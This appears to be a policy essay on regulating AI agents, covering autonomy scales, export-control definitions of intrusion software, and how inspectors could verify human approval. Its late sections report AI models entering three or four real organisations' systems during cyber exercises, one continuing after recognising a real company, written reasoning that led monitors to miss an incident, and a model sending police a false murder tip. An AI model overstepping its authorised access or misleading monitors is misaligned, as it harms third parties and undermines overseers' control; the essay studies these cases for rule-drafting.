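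This works reasonably well for driving, where people broadly agree on what the tasks are. For a general-purpose agent, nobody can say which set of tasks "the majority of tasks" refers to. The scale also mixes autonomy with capability. If the maintenance firm installs a better model and keeps every approval step, the agent may handle more faults alone and move up a level. A legislator might welcome a rule that tightens automatically as models improve, but the firm would face stricter duties without having reduced its supervision.

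*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, uses levels of autonomy to assign liability for harm. It grades agents from 1 to 5 by how general their functions are, whether the user or the system controls when and how they act, and how much access they have to outside tools and environments. It draws on British law on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car towards the manufacturer or software developer when the car drives itself.

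Liability would fall mostly on users at levels 1 to 3 and shift away from them at levels 4 and 5, although the brief's summary starts the shift at level 3. At level 5, strict liability might apply, so a developer could have to pay damages even after taking every reasonable precaution. Interface expects this to encourage developers to build in approval steps and other controls.

The incentive for users is less helpful, because if less control means less liability, a user can reduce their exposure by choosing a more autonomous agent and leaving it alone. Interface recognises this danger and would keep users responsible for choosing and overseeing agents carefully. It also admits that measuring levels of autonomy is an unsolved problem. *Acting with AI* (2026) instead sorts cases by the interaction that led to the harm: using the agent purely as a tool, planning with it, or "autonomous drift".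 A court can make that judgement once it has the facts, but this approach gives developers less guidance beforehand.

### One agent on five scales

OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, shows how much the scales differ. Feng and colleagues rated Operator on their own scale, and the other placements below come from applying each scale's published criteria to an agent that works on the open web but checks in with its user.

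| Scale | What it grades | Where Operator falls |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 2 of 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The range of tasks handled alone | Probably A.3, on a scale from A.0 to A.5 |
| Interface | Generality, control and access | Level 3 or 4 of 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | What the code lets the model decide | Probably level 4 of 5 |
| Osogami | Consecutive actions without a check | No level; it depends on the count |

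The A.3 placement follows from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's classification of a similar system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control. Mitchell and colleagues put agents on their fourth level if the model chooses which functions to run, when and how to run them, and whether to continue. Operator scores low on Feng and colleagues' scale because its user can work alongside it, but high on Mitchell and colleagues' scale because the model picks the next step.

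Operator could be level 3 or level 4 on Interface's scale, and the difference could cost somebody a lot of money. Its open-ended tasks and web access point to level 4, while its regular requests for approval point to level 3. But Interface also mentions approval of plans and transactions as safeguards a level 4 agent might have. The user would probably bear the loss at level 3, while much of it would move to the developer at level 4. An injured customer could spend months in court arguing about the level before the court considered what went wrong.

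### Should the law ban full autonomy?

Some drafters may want to prohibit the top level of a scale. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Below that level, a model may choose among functions, but people decide which functions exist, so developers can, for example, block an agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that creates new functions can open a security hole that its developers did not foresee, or build a process that gets around a safeguard.

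They review product descriptions, industry surveys, news and research, and judge how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They conclude that risks to people increase as users give up control. Errors can build on each other over many steps, and "seemingly safe individual operations could combine in harmful ways". They argue from plausible risks and give no accident rates for agents at different levels of autonomy. They also find that some benefits, such as assistance and relevance, increase with autonomy, so the case for a ban depends on semi-autonomous agents providing enough of these benefits.

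Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The case strongly supports human judgement before an irreversible military decision, but it is weaker support for banning autonomy in an agent whose worst mistake would be an incorrect chart.

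The main reply is that autonomy may be harmless if an agent has little power to affect anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure that power with a separate "efficacy" scale, which combines an agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in. They give AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the same autonomy level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but a lower efficacy score (E.1 rather than E.3) because it can affect only a game. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what people intend.

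Feng and colleagues also see a possible case for level 5 agents in a sandbox, a computer environment that keeps their actions from affecting the outside world. They add that involving the user could sometimes make the result worse, for instance if the information is too complex for the user to understand.

This reply is effective against a ban on every agent that runs without human involvement, since that would cover an unattended agent whose only tool is a calculator. It is less effective against the ban Mitchell and colleagues propose. Their definition of full autonomy requires that an agent can write and run new code, which the calculator agent cannot do, so the definition already includes much of what Feng and colleagues call agency.

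A ban's effect would still depend on its wording. In their table of autonomy levels, Mitchell and colleagues describe the top level as a model that "creates & executes new code", without mentioning constraints. A law copied from that line could ban a coding agent even if a programmer reviewed everything it wrote. If the law added the words "beyond predefined constraints", it might allow the same agent inside a sandbox, provided the law also named the computers, networks and accounts the agent could reach.

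That version is more sensible, but it works only if the sandbox holds, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about capable agents escaping. They also stress that new tools can change an agent's classification, so any exemption for a contained agent should end when someone connects it to something new.

### What a limit on autonomy misses

A system can do serious harm without acting alone. Osogami describes lawyers who filed a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a professor who insisted on failing students because ChatGPT wrongly identified their work as its own. In another case, a woman lost €830,000 to fraudsters who used AI-generated photographs and news articles to convince her that she was dating an actor. People made every consequential decision in these cases, so even a strict limit on autonomy would have allowed these uses of AI.

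Close supervision does not protect against a supervisor who intends harm. Someone who wants to attack a waterworks can direct an agent at level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale and approve each command personally. The agent's constant requests for instructions would only give the attacker more precise control.

Honest supervisors can also approve something disastrous. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and the cost of reversing it, not on who authorised it. If an engineer mistakenly approves the deletion of the accountant's backups, the backups are as lost as if the agent had deleted them unasked. Similarly, Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a simple approval to do so are on different levels of autonomy but may pose similar risks.

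Several frameworks deal with this by grading consequences separately. *Recursive Governance* pairs its autonomy levels with an impact score from 1 to 10, and gives the maximum to an agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. The two measures overlap in that example, because the lack of human confirmation also counts toward the impact score. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) separates them more clearly, treating capability, autonomy and field of use as different reasons for moving a system to a stricter tier. Control of critical infrastructure is one of its high-consequence fields, so the maintenance firm's agent could face tighter rules at the waterworks than at the accountant's office, even if an engineer approved every change at both.

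## Settling what the words cover

A firm that must keep its agent away from "critical infrastructure", or have a person "approve" each change, needs to know what those words cover. American export officials have faced the same problem in deciding which software to control. Defining the software by its effect covered many tools that defenders use, while defining it by a list of features let a developer escape the control by leaving out one feature.

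### "Intrusion software": a definition by effect

In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for breaking into computers and other networked devices. Their definition of "intrusion software" has two elements, and a program must meet both:

- Somebody specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures.
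- It extracts or modifies data, or it changes the "standard execution path" of another program so that the device runs instructions from outside.

The new entries controlled the platforms that produce and direct intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop either the platforms or the software. They did not control the software itself, so researchers could still send each other malware samples.

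BIS (2015) proposed matching American rules that would require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The proposal covered products specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with, intrusion software". It drew almost 300 comments, according to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule that replaced it. Many commenters argued that the entries covered more than their drafters intended and would burden legitimate business with licensing. Many also feared that the limits on technical knowledge could cripple security research.

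Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, explained in one of these comments how the wording covered defensive work. Antivirus companies study captured malware by running it in a sandbox, which has to communicate with the malware and so falls directly under the words "communication with". Training courses have students break into deliberately weak programs, which means generating and delivering intrusion software. Bratus also cited a Cisco tool that exploited a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover victims' files. That example is more debatable, because a court might not regard a criminal program's defences as "protective countermeasures".

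The limits on technical knowledge would also have affected universities. Under American rules, sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, and many of the graduate students Bratus supervised were foreign. Published research was exempt. But companies often let researchers examine their products only under confidentiality agreements, so the findings stayed unpublished and the exemption did not apply.

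### Testing the words on a penetration-testing tool

Suppose the accountant hires the maintenance firm for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network to find its weaknesses. The firm uses a commercial toolkit to generate, deliver and communicate with a small program. The program is intrusion software because it gets past the accountant's antivirus software and makes the mail server run the tester's commands. Under the 2015 proposal, the toolkit's maker would have needed a licence to export the toolkit anywhere but Canada.

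The accountant asked for all of this, but neither element of the definition depends on the owner's consent. In answers that Bratus quotes, BIS accepted that the proposal covered penetration-testing products and said it knew of no other defensive products that would need a licence. The exemption for published software would also have let a free toolkit such as Metasploit circulate openly while a paid competitor with the same functions needed licences.

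The definition was also too narrow. BIS explained that the proposal did not cover knowledge for developing malware designed to do other things, such as damage or destroy infrastructure, which is probably the kind a waterworks would fear most.

A drafter should test a definition like this against a range of lawful tools and real attacks, with help from people who use the tools, before anyone agrees to it. American researchers got their chance to comment two years after the Wassenaar states had settled the text, so correcting it required a new agreement among all the states.

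### The 2017 revision and the 2021 licence exception

The United States did not adopt the proposal and went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017. The states agreed on three main changes, which Wassenaar published in December 2017. They replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control". They excluded knowledge shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", so a researcher could report a flaw to whoever would fix it. They also excluded products that only provide basic software updates. This applies only if the system's administrator has authorised the update, according to DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's guide to the American version.

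The antivirus company's sandbox is probably outside the revised entry because it only receives and observes malware. The penetration-testing toolkit is still covered because it generates and delivers intrusion software. The accountant's permission for the test would make no difference, because the 2017 changes made consent relevant only to software updates.

BIS made consent relevant to such toolkits with an interim rule issued in October 2021, which took effect in January 2022, about eight years after the original Wassenaar decision. The rule created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies export these items to most countries without a licence. An exporter can't use the exception if it has reason to know that someone will use the item to affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of a system without permission from the system's owner,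 operator or administrator. The toolkit's maker could therefore supply a tester working for the accountant, but not somebody it had reason to think was a burglar. In 2020, exporters made 980 shipments under the entries that the rule later amended, and BIS counted 120 that would have needed a licence under the new terms.

The exception has further limits based on the destination and the user, and those limits have exceptions of their own. DLA Piper warned that this complexity might still discourage lawful work. The firm also advised that exporters could use the exception for government users in countries such as China and Russia when responding to a cyber incident. But BIS, which wrote the rule, explained that the exception makes no such allowance, although a separate note exempts the technical knowledge that people exchange in such a response.

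Ordinary companies have little chance of correctly applying exceptions to exceptions that specialists disagree about. It is safer to put the fact that separates lawful from unlawful use, here the target's consent, into the definition itself. Export officials had some excuse for leaving consent out, because nobody knows when a tool is shipped whether its future targets will consent. A rule about what an AI agent does can include consent because it can apply to the operation itself, when there is already a record of whether the target consented.

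### Entry 0D521: a definition by features

In January 2020, BIS began requiring a licence to export one kind of AI software, listed as entry 0D521, to any country except Canada. The entry covered only software that trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used to recognise objects in pictures, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite photographs. The software also had to handle point clouds, which are sets of data points that map a surface. Braverman and Wong (2020) pointed out in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* that the control extended to some software for autonomous vehicles.

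The entry covers only software that is specially designed for that training and meets all four conditions in BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020).

| Condition | A change that would leave it unmet |
|---|---|
| A graphical interface lets the user pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to create positive and negative samples | Import images that somebody has labelled elsewhere |
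| The software makes the positive samples more uniform in scale, colour and rotation | Leave the colours alone |
| It trains a deep convolutional neural network to detect the object from the samples | Train a different type of model |
| The trained network finds objects by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive samples | Recognise objects without comparing rotational patterns |

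Any one of these changes would probably be enough. The law firm WSGR advised that the entry likely did not cover software missing even one of the four conditions, though it likely did cover separate programs that together met all four. Another firm, Paul Hastings, added that software merely capable of such training was covered only if someone had developed it for that purpose.

This definition is easy to verify, since two engineers with a copy of the program should agree on whether it has a graphical interface. But its conditions describe only one way to find tanks in satellite photographs, and a product could do that just as well without meeting them. Because "and" joins the conditions, each detail the drafters added for precision gave developers another way to avoid the restriction. A drafter who wants to restrict a result should describe the result, and connect any list of methods with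 "or".

The control was also temporary. BIS had put 0D521 in a series for items that the United States wants to control before other countries have agreed to do the same. An entry lasts one year, and BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international regime. A longer extension requires a senior official to find that it serves national security or foreign policy.

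The United States sent its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year. But the pandemic prevented Wassenaar from meeting formally in 2020 and left too little time for the proposal in 2021, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS used both extensions, which moved the end date to 6 January 2023.

The control then lapsed. In June 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of these temporary entries, still gave the same end date and showed no amendment since January 2022. An item becomes "EAR99" on its entry's end date unless BIS renews the entry or moves the item elsewhere on the list. EAR99 covers items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list, and most exports of them need no licence. The table still contains the full text of 0D521, so an exporter who overlooked the date could think the control was still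 in force.

An expiry date makes sense for a rule about a technique that may soon be obsolete. In this case, the date made a national control depend on the timetable of an international body that wasn't meeting. A drafter who includes an expiry date should also name the person who must decide on renewal, and remove the text if the rule lapses.

### "Specially designed" and the one-feature test for drones

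American officials can also define an item by what it was developed for. The "catch" stage of the "specially designed" test in BIS's *Part 772* covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in a list entry. It also covers parts, accessories and software for use with a listed item.

The "release" stage then exempts parts, accessories and software that meet any of six conditions. One condition is that an equivalent part is already in production for an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product, whatever the part's original purpose. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security would accept a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft if engineers had changed its shape solely to fit it into a military aircraft. If they had also changed the fuel flow, the pump would no longer be equivalent.

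Other grounds depend on what the developer intended, and the exporter can use them only if documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts, prove that intent. BIS also avoided the word "insignificant" because it found it too subjective, so the release stage names ordinary screws instead.

The documents requirement would suit AI rules well, because it gives an inspector something to check besides the developer's current account of its intentions. The test as a whole would suit them less well, because one of its grounds for release covers software developed for general purposes, with no particular product in mind. A general-purpose agent would probably qualify, even if it could break into a waterworks' computer systems.

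In August 2026, BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* raised a flight-time limit for drones and gave guidance on which ones count as specially designed for military use. Under the central passage, quoted by the law firm WSGR, a drone needs review if its maker designed or modified it for a military customer by adding "at least one feature or capability" that a civil version would not have, "regardless of significance". The review applies the "specially designed" definition, so the added feature alone does not decide the outcome. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, says the main question is whether the maker specially designed the drone for a military use, not just how well it performs.

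Removing one feature could take a product outside 0D521, whereas adding one can bring a drone under review. A manufacturer that fits a radio for an army's private network can't avoid the review by calling the radio a minor part. It could still offer the radio to farmers and claim a civil purpose, so a reviewer should ask whether any farmer has bought one.

The guidance is less clear about capabilities. BIS would probably treat certain drones "capable of performing military reconnaissance, surveillance, or combat support" as specially designed for military use. But an ordinary camera drone can watch a military base, so this wording is hard to reconcile with a test of purpose. BIS added that other capabilities might also count but, as Steptoe notes, declined to elaborate. A rule with such broad criteria needs an office that can quickly answer exporters' requests for official rulings.

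### Defining an "offensive cyber operation"

Now suppose a contract forbids the maintenance firm's agent to carry out any "offensive cyber operation". Without a definition, the firm could argue that a penetration test is defensive because it improves security, and a customer could argue that it is offensive because it uses an attacker's methods. The history of "intrusion software" suggests defining the operation by its effect and the lack of consent:

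*An AI system carries out an offensive cyber operation if it does any of the following to a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator: gains access to it, copies or alters its data, or disrupts its operation.*

The phrase "any of the following" avoids the weakness of 0D521, and the word "disrupts" covers the destructive attacks that the 2015 proposal left out. The definition applies to conduct, so possessing a penetration-testing toolkit is not a breach. The accountant's test is allowed, but the agent would break the rule by using the same toolkit on the firm next door.

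Some cases are still uncertain. The agent might scan a stranger's server to see which network connections it accepts, without trying to log in, and lawyers could argue about whether that is "access". The accountant might consent to a test of a rented cloud server without asking the company that owns it. The contract can settle both questions by stating whether scanning counts as access and whose permission is needed when several parties share a system. It should also require written permission that names the systems and dates. Otherwise, an agent could start with the mail server and move on to the payroll system.

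### Defining "without meaningful human involvement"

Another clause might require an outside audit whenever the agent changes a network "without meaningful human involvement". "Meaningful" is as subjective as the word "insignificant" that BIS avoided. "Involvement" could refer to anything from choosing the goal to reading the log the next morning. A more precise clause would replace both words with facts that somebody can check:

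*A change has meaningful human involvement only if a person with authority to refuse it saw the specific change and the system it would affect, and approved it before it took effect.*

Here, every condition should be necessary. A long list of conditions joined by "and" weakens a ban, because the ban doesn't cover a product that fails any one of them. It strengthens a requirement for human approval, because the firm has to satisfy every part. The table applies both definitions to the maintenance firm's agent.

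| What happens | Offensive cyber operation? | Without meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes settings on the accountant's server during a test the accountant ordered, and an engineer reads and approves each change first | No | No |
| It runs the same test overnight, within limits the engineer set that evening | No | Yes |
| It enters a neighbouring firm's server and alters files with nobody watching | Yes | Yes |
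| It alters those files after the engineer approves a list of forty changes without opening any of them | Yes | Unclear: did the engineer "see" the change? |
| It runs a script that makes a thousand changes to the accountant's server, after the engineer approves a summary written by another agent | No | Unclear: is the summary specific enough? |
| It changes a cloud server with the accountant's permission but not the hosting company's, and the engineer reads and approves each change | Unclear: whose permission counts? | No |

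The autonomy term leaves more borderline cases, and probably would with other examples too. Permission to enter a system is usually a single decision that can be made beforehand and put in writing, whereas human involvement is a matter of degree and has to be judged again for every change. A stricter definition could require the engineer to open each item and view the full script, but an engineer could do both without understanding either.

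The American rule on development documents offers a way to settle doubtful cases. The clause could treat a change as unsupervised unless records made at the time show what the engineer saw and when they approved it. Such records would not prove that the engineer thought about the decision, but poor records would count against the firm.

The advantage of an action-type term depends on the effect a drafter wants to restrict. Consent separates a penetration test from a burglary fairly cleanly, but no similar fact separates manipulation from persuasion. A ban on manipulation could easily produce more borderline cases than a rule requiring a person to approve every message.

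## Checking whether the rule is obeyed

Suppose an inspector visits the maintenance firm to check two clauses. One forbids the firm's agent to enter, alter or disrupt a computer system without permission from whoever runs it. The other requires an outside audit of any change that no person saw and approved beforehand. The inspector wasn't there when the agent acted, so they have to work from whatever evidence remains.

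### What an inspector can observe

| Evidence | Who holds it | Can someone alter it? | When it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on third parties | The owner of the affected system | The firm usually can't, but the owner may overwrite the traces without recognising them | Only after the agent has acted |
| Logs of the agent's actions | The firm, the agent's maker and the model's provider, each with a different part | The firm can edit its own part | As the agent acts |
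| Permissions | The firm, and whoever runs the systems the agent can reach | In seconds, though a good system records each change | Before the agent acts |
| Code | The developer, and the firm if it has modified the agent | Easily, unless the inspector has an earlier copy to compare | Before the agent acts |
| Human approvals | The firm | Yes, and an employee can also approve without reading | Just before each action |

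The most convincing evidence that an agent broke the ban on unauthorised access is on other people's computers, where the firm usually can't alter or delete it. But this evidence appears only after a breach, and the victim has to notice it and work out whose agent was responsible. The agent's permissions can be checked earlier. If the agent was never given a password for a pump controller, it is unlikely to have breached that controller, though it might have found a password that somebody left in a file.

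The audit clause depends mainly on code, which can show whether the agent has to wait for a person, and on approval records, which can show whether anyone responded. But Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but an inspector can't distinguish considered approval from nominal oversight, in which a person's approval is a formality that doesn't affect the outcome.

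Logs help in checking compliance with both clauses, especially when several parties hold them. The model's provider has the agent's requests, the firm has a record of what its tools did, and the accountant's server lists who logged in. If the firm deletes an hour from its own log, comparing it with the other records will reveal the gap.

### Rating autonomy from code

Code is attractive evidence because an inspector can read it before anyone runs the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tested whether people could rate autonomy by reading code. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for making agents. Five were the most popular projects that depended on the framework, and they chose the other five for their significance.

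Three researchers rated each application on five criteria. Two concern impact, meaning what the system could do, which is closer to agency than to autonomy as defined here. The other three concern oversight, meaning how people monitor and direct the system.

| Criterion | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy | Applications rated low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 |
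| Impact: environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Oversight: order of work | Fixed in advance | Flexible but finite | No set end | 2 / 5 / 3 |
| Oversight: human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 |
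| Oversight: visibility | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They agreed most about the order of work (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), less about environment (0.60) and visibility (0.47), and least about which actions an application could take (0.30).

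This result is encouraging for autonomy-graded rules. AutoGen has a single setting for human involvement, with the values "never", "terminate" and "always", so a reader knows where to look. An agent's possible actions are harder to identify because developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks. An inspector with only the code would probably find it harder to tell whether an agent could reach a waterworks than whether it waits for approval. But the sample was small and came from one framework, and a score of 0.65 is well below the level at which two inspectors would reliably agree.

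Even the human involvement setting can be misleading. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but it may carry on after a delay if the developer has provided an automatic reply. Two of the applications each had one sub-agent that waited for a person, while the sub-agents doing the work did not. The raters gave one application the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement and the other the highest. A law that based duties on that rating would treat the two products very differently.

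Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. They say this may depend on which actions need approval. The setting doesn't record which actions those are, so an inspector would also have to read the rest of the code.

A regulator can learn much less from code about how an application is used. Some of the ten applications are platforms on which customers build their own agents and choose how autonomous to make them. Cihon and colleagues add that inspecting code does not show how an agent adjusts to its user, how it behaves in unfamiliar surroundings, or whether the user is competent to supervise it. Inspection would, however, show a regulator where a framework's default settings matter. Most developers in the pilot kept AutoGen's defaults, although one application consistently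 ran code outside the protective container. A rule about the defaults in a popular framework could therefore affect many products.

### Autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed a setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

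The code was the same for both groups. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a user who changes the setting moves from approver to observer. An autonomy certificate based on the design could therefore be accurate when issued, but an inspector could learn little from it about how a customer runs the agent six months later.

A supplier can also change the level of autonomy for its customers. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several Claude Code subscription plans. In this mode, software screens the agent's actions instead of a person approving each one. The programmer Simon Willison considers this safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, though he notes that the software would still have missed 11% of the dangerous actions in a test. Under the audit clause, every change made in auto mode would count as unsupervised, even if the software caught more mistakes than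 a tired engineer would.

Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic infers that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. It argues against laws that require approval of every action and wants regulators to ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene.

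That argument has some merit, but Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers face fewer interruptions. The study didn't compare the harm that resulted from the two styles of supervision. Anthropic's preferred standard is also harder to verify, because an approval records a time and a name, while an engineer who watched attentively for three hours and had no reason to intervene may leave no trace.

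A small sample could easily miss the most autonomous uses. The median turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An inspector who checked 100 turns at random would have about a one in ten chance of seeing one that long. The increase in length was steady and did not jump with each new model, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed to it.

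Anthropic can see much less when customers build their own agents on its models. It had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), and about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), although complex tasks are often where a regulator would most want it.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates as an upper bound. But a customer's staff may review the results in a system that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also can't reliably link separate requests into one session or tell whether an agent's financial trades were real. A provider in this position could not enforce Osogami's limit on consecutive actions, because it would not know which actions were consecutive. It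 would have to rely on a count from the customer whose compliance it was checking.

### Methods from research on AI treaties

Governments that distrust each other have an even harder problem, since one party may spend heavily to hide a breach. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of AI chips were what the country claimed, and that there were no undeclared ones. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of assurance:

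- security features built into the chips, which could record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Whistleblowing and interviews need relatively little preparation. The technical methods need much more research, and until that is done, a determined government could probably get around them. Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and found plausible ways to address each obstacle they identified. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

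The methods cover rules about measurable properties of models, data (including a deployed model's prompts and outputs) and code. They best suit a ban on a dangerous capability, because inspectors can test the declared model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how secure hardware could help confirm that the tested model is the one in use. They warn that the tests are still immature, so inspectors might test the right model and still miss the capability.

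Rules on use are harder to check. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. A rule covering 90% of a large model's training data could be checked, but a rule covering all of it might not be, since somebody could break it with a small amount of computing. Most bans on effects or targets have the same problem, because a single intrusion breaks them. They note that built-in chip features and data interception might eventually work for small-scale use, but staff reports probably would not, because so few people need to know about it.

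Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Monitoring how people use a model requires knowing about every copy of it. Their most promising suggestion is to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, inside a data centre and monitor the data centre closely. This can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download. They also find that physical inspections, which export officials already use to check on buyers, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

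Neither study focuses on human approval, and their technical methods would help little in checking it. A chip may do the same calculations whether an engineer or a script sent the word "approved". Staff are a better source, since engineers know whether they read the changes they signed off. An inspector checking a rule based on degree of autonomy should interview them privately and protect any who report a false record. Under the ban, staff can report a deliberate attack, but not an intrusion they don't know their agent carried out.

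The division between declared and undeclared uses also works for a small company. The inspector could compare the maintenance firm's logs with the model provider's bills. If the provider charged for 10,000 requests and the logs contain 9,000, the firm has to explain the missing 1,000. The firm could evade this check by running a second model on its own machines, which is the small-scale equivalent of a hidden data centre. Matching bills to logs takes little work and would help with both clauses, but it shows only whether the logs are complete. The inspector would still have to judge what is in them.

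### When the agent mistakes its target

Two disclosures by Anthropic in 2026 show how a ban on an effect or target might work when nobody intended a breach. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Anthropic's models had to break into fictional companies. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left the test machines online, and the models entered the systems of three real organisations. In one case, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's web domain.

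Anthropic found the incidents after the fact, in a review it began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. By the next day it had identified all three, after examining 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the first search had overlooked, and these led it to a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found no other incidents as serious as those four.

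The models clearly broke the ban on unauthorised access in all four cases, because they got into systems without the owners' permission. Their beliefs about the target do not affect this finding.

If the ban had depended on knowledge or purpose, the answer would have been less stable, because Anthropic changed its account of what the models believed during the same intrusions. In July, it judged that the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the simulation. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and it regretted making such strong claims about their beliefs. One model had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

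An agent's written reasoning can also mislead an automated inspector. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth, the monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed one incident. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to classify its actions as causing no real harm. An inspector should first examine what the agent did and to whose system, then read its explanation.

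The instructions in these exercises never specified which systems the models could attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that an attack was unauthorised, one model became much less likely to continue. A drafter could therefore require the operator to show the agent, before it starts, the written permission naming the systems it may enter. An inspector can check that document before any harm occurs and later compare it with the network records.

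An autonomy-graded rule would have applied earlier. In each run, the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours with no human turns between its actions. Anyone looking at the setup could have seen on the first day that no person was approving the steps, whereas even Anthropic did not know the targets were real. If the rule had required someone to review unattended tests every few hours, the reviewer might have noticed the internet connection. But the rule would not have made the intrusions easier to identify afterwards.

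### When nobody notices the effect

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

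Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after it was submitted. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published an account of this and other cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

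A ban on sending false information to the police would easily cover this case. Finding the breach was much harder, although the evidence existed from the first day. Once the police knew what to look for, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter prevented harm but also removed the most likely way for anyone to notice the breach. Anthropic's records could link the submission to its model, but in the website's records it looked like any other spam.

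A drafter could shorten this delay by requiring agents to identify themselves and their operator when they submit a form. The website could then have rejected the tip or reported it that day. A second clause could set a deadline for telling the affected party, starting when the operator discovers the breach. A deadline alone would have helped less here, because it would not have started until Anthropic looked. The rule also needs to require regular searches of the logs, or an operator could avoid the deadline by never searching.

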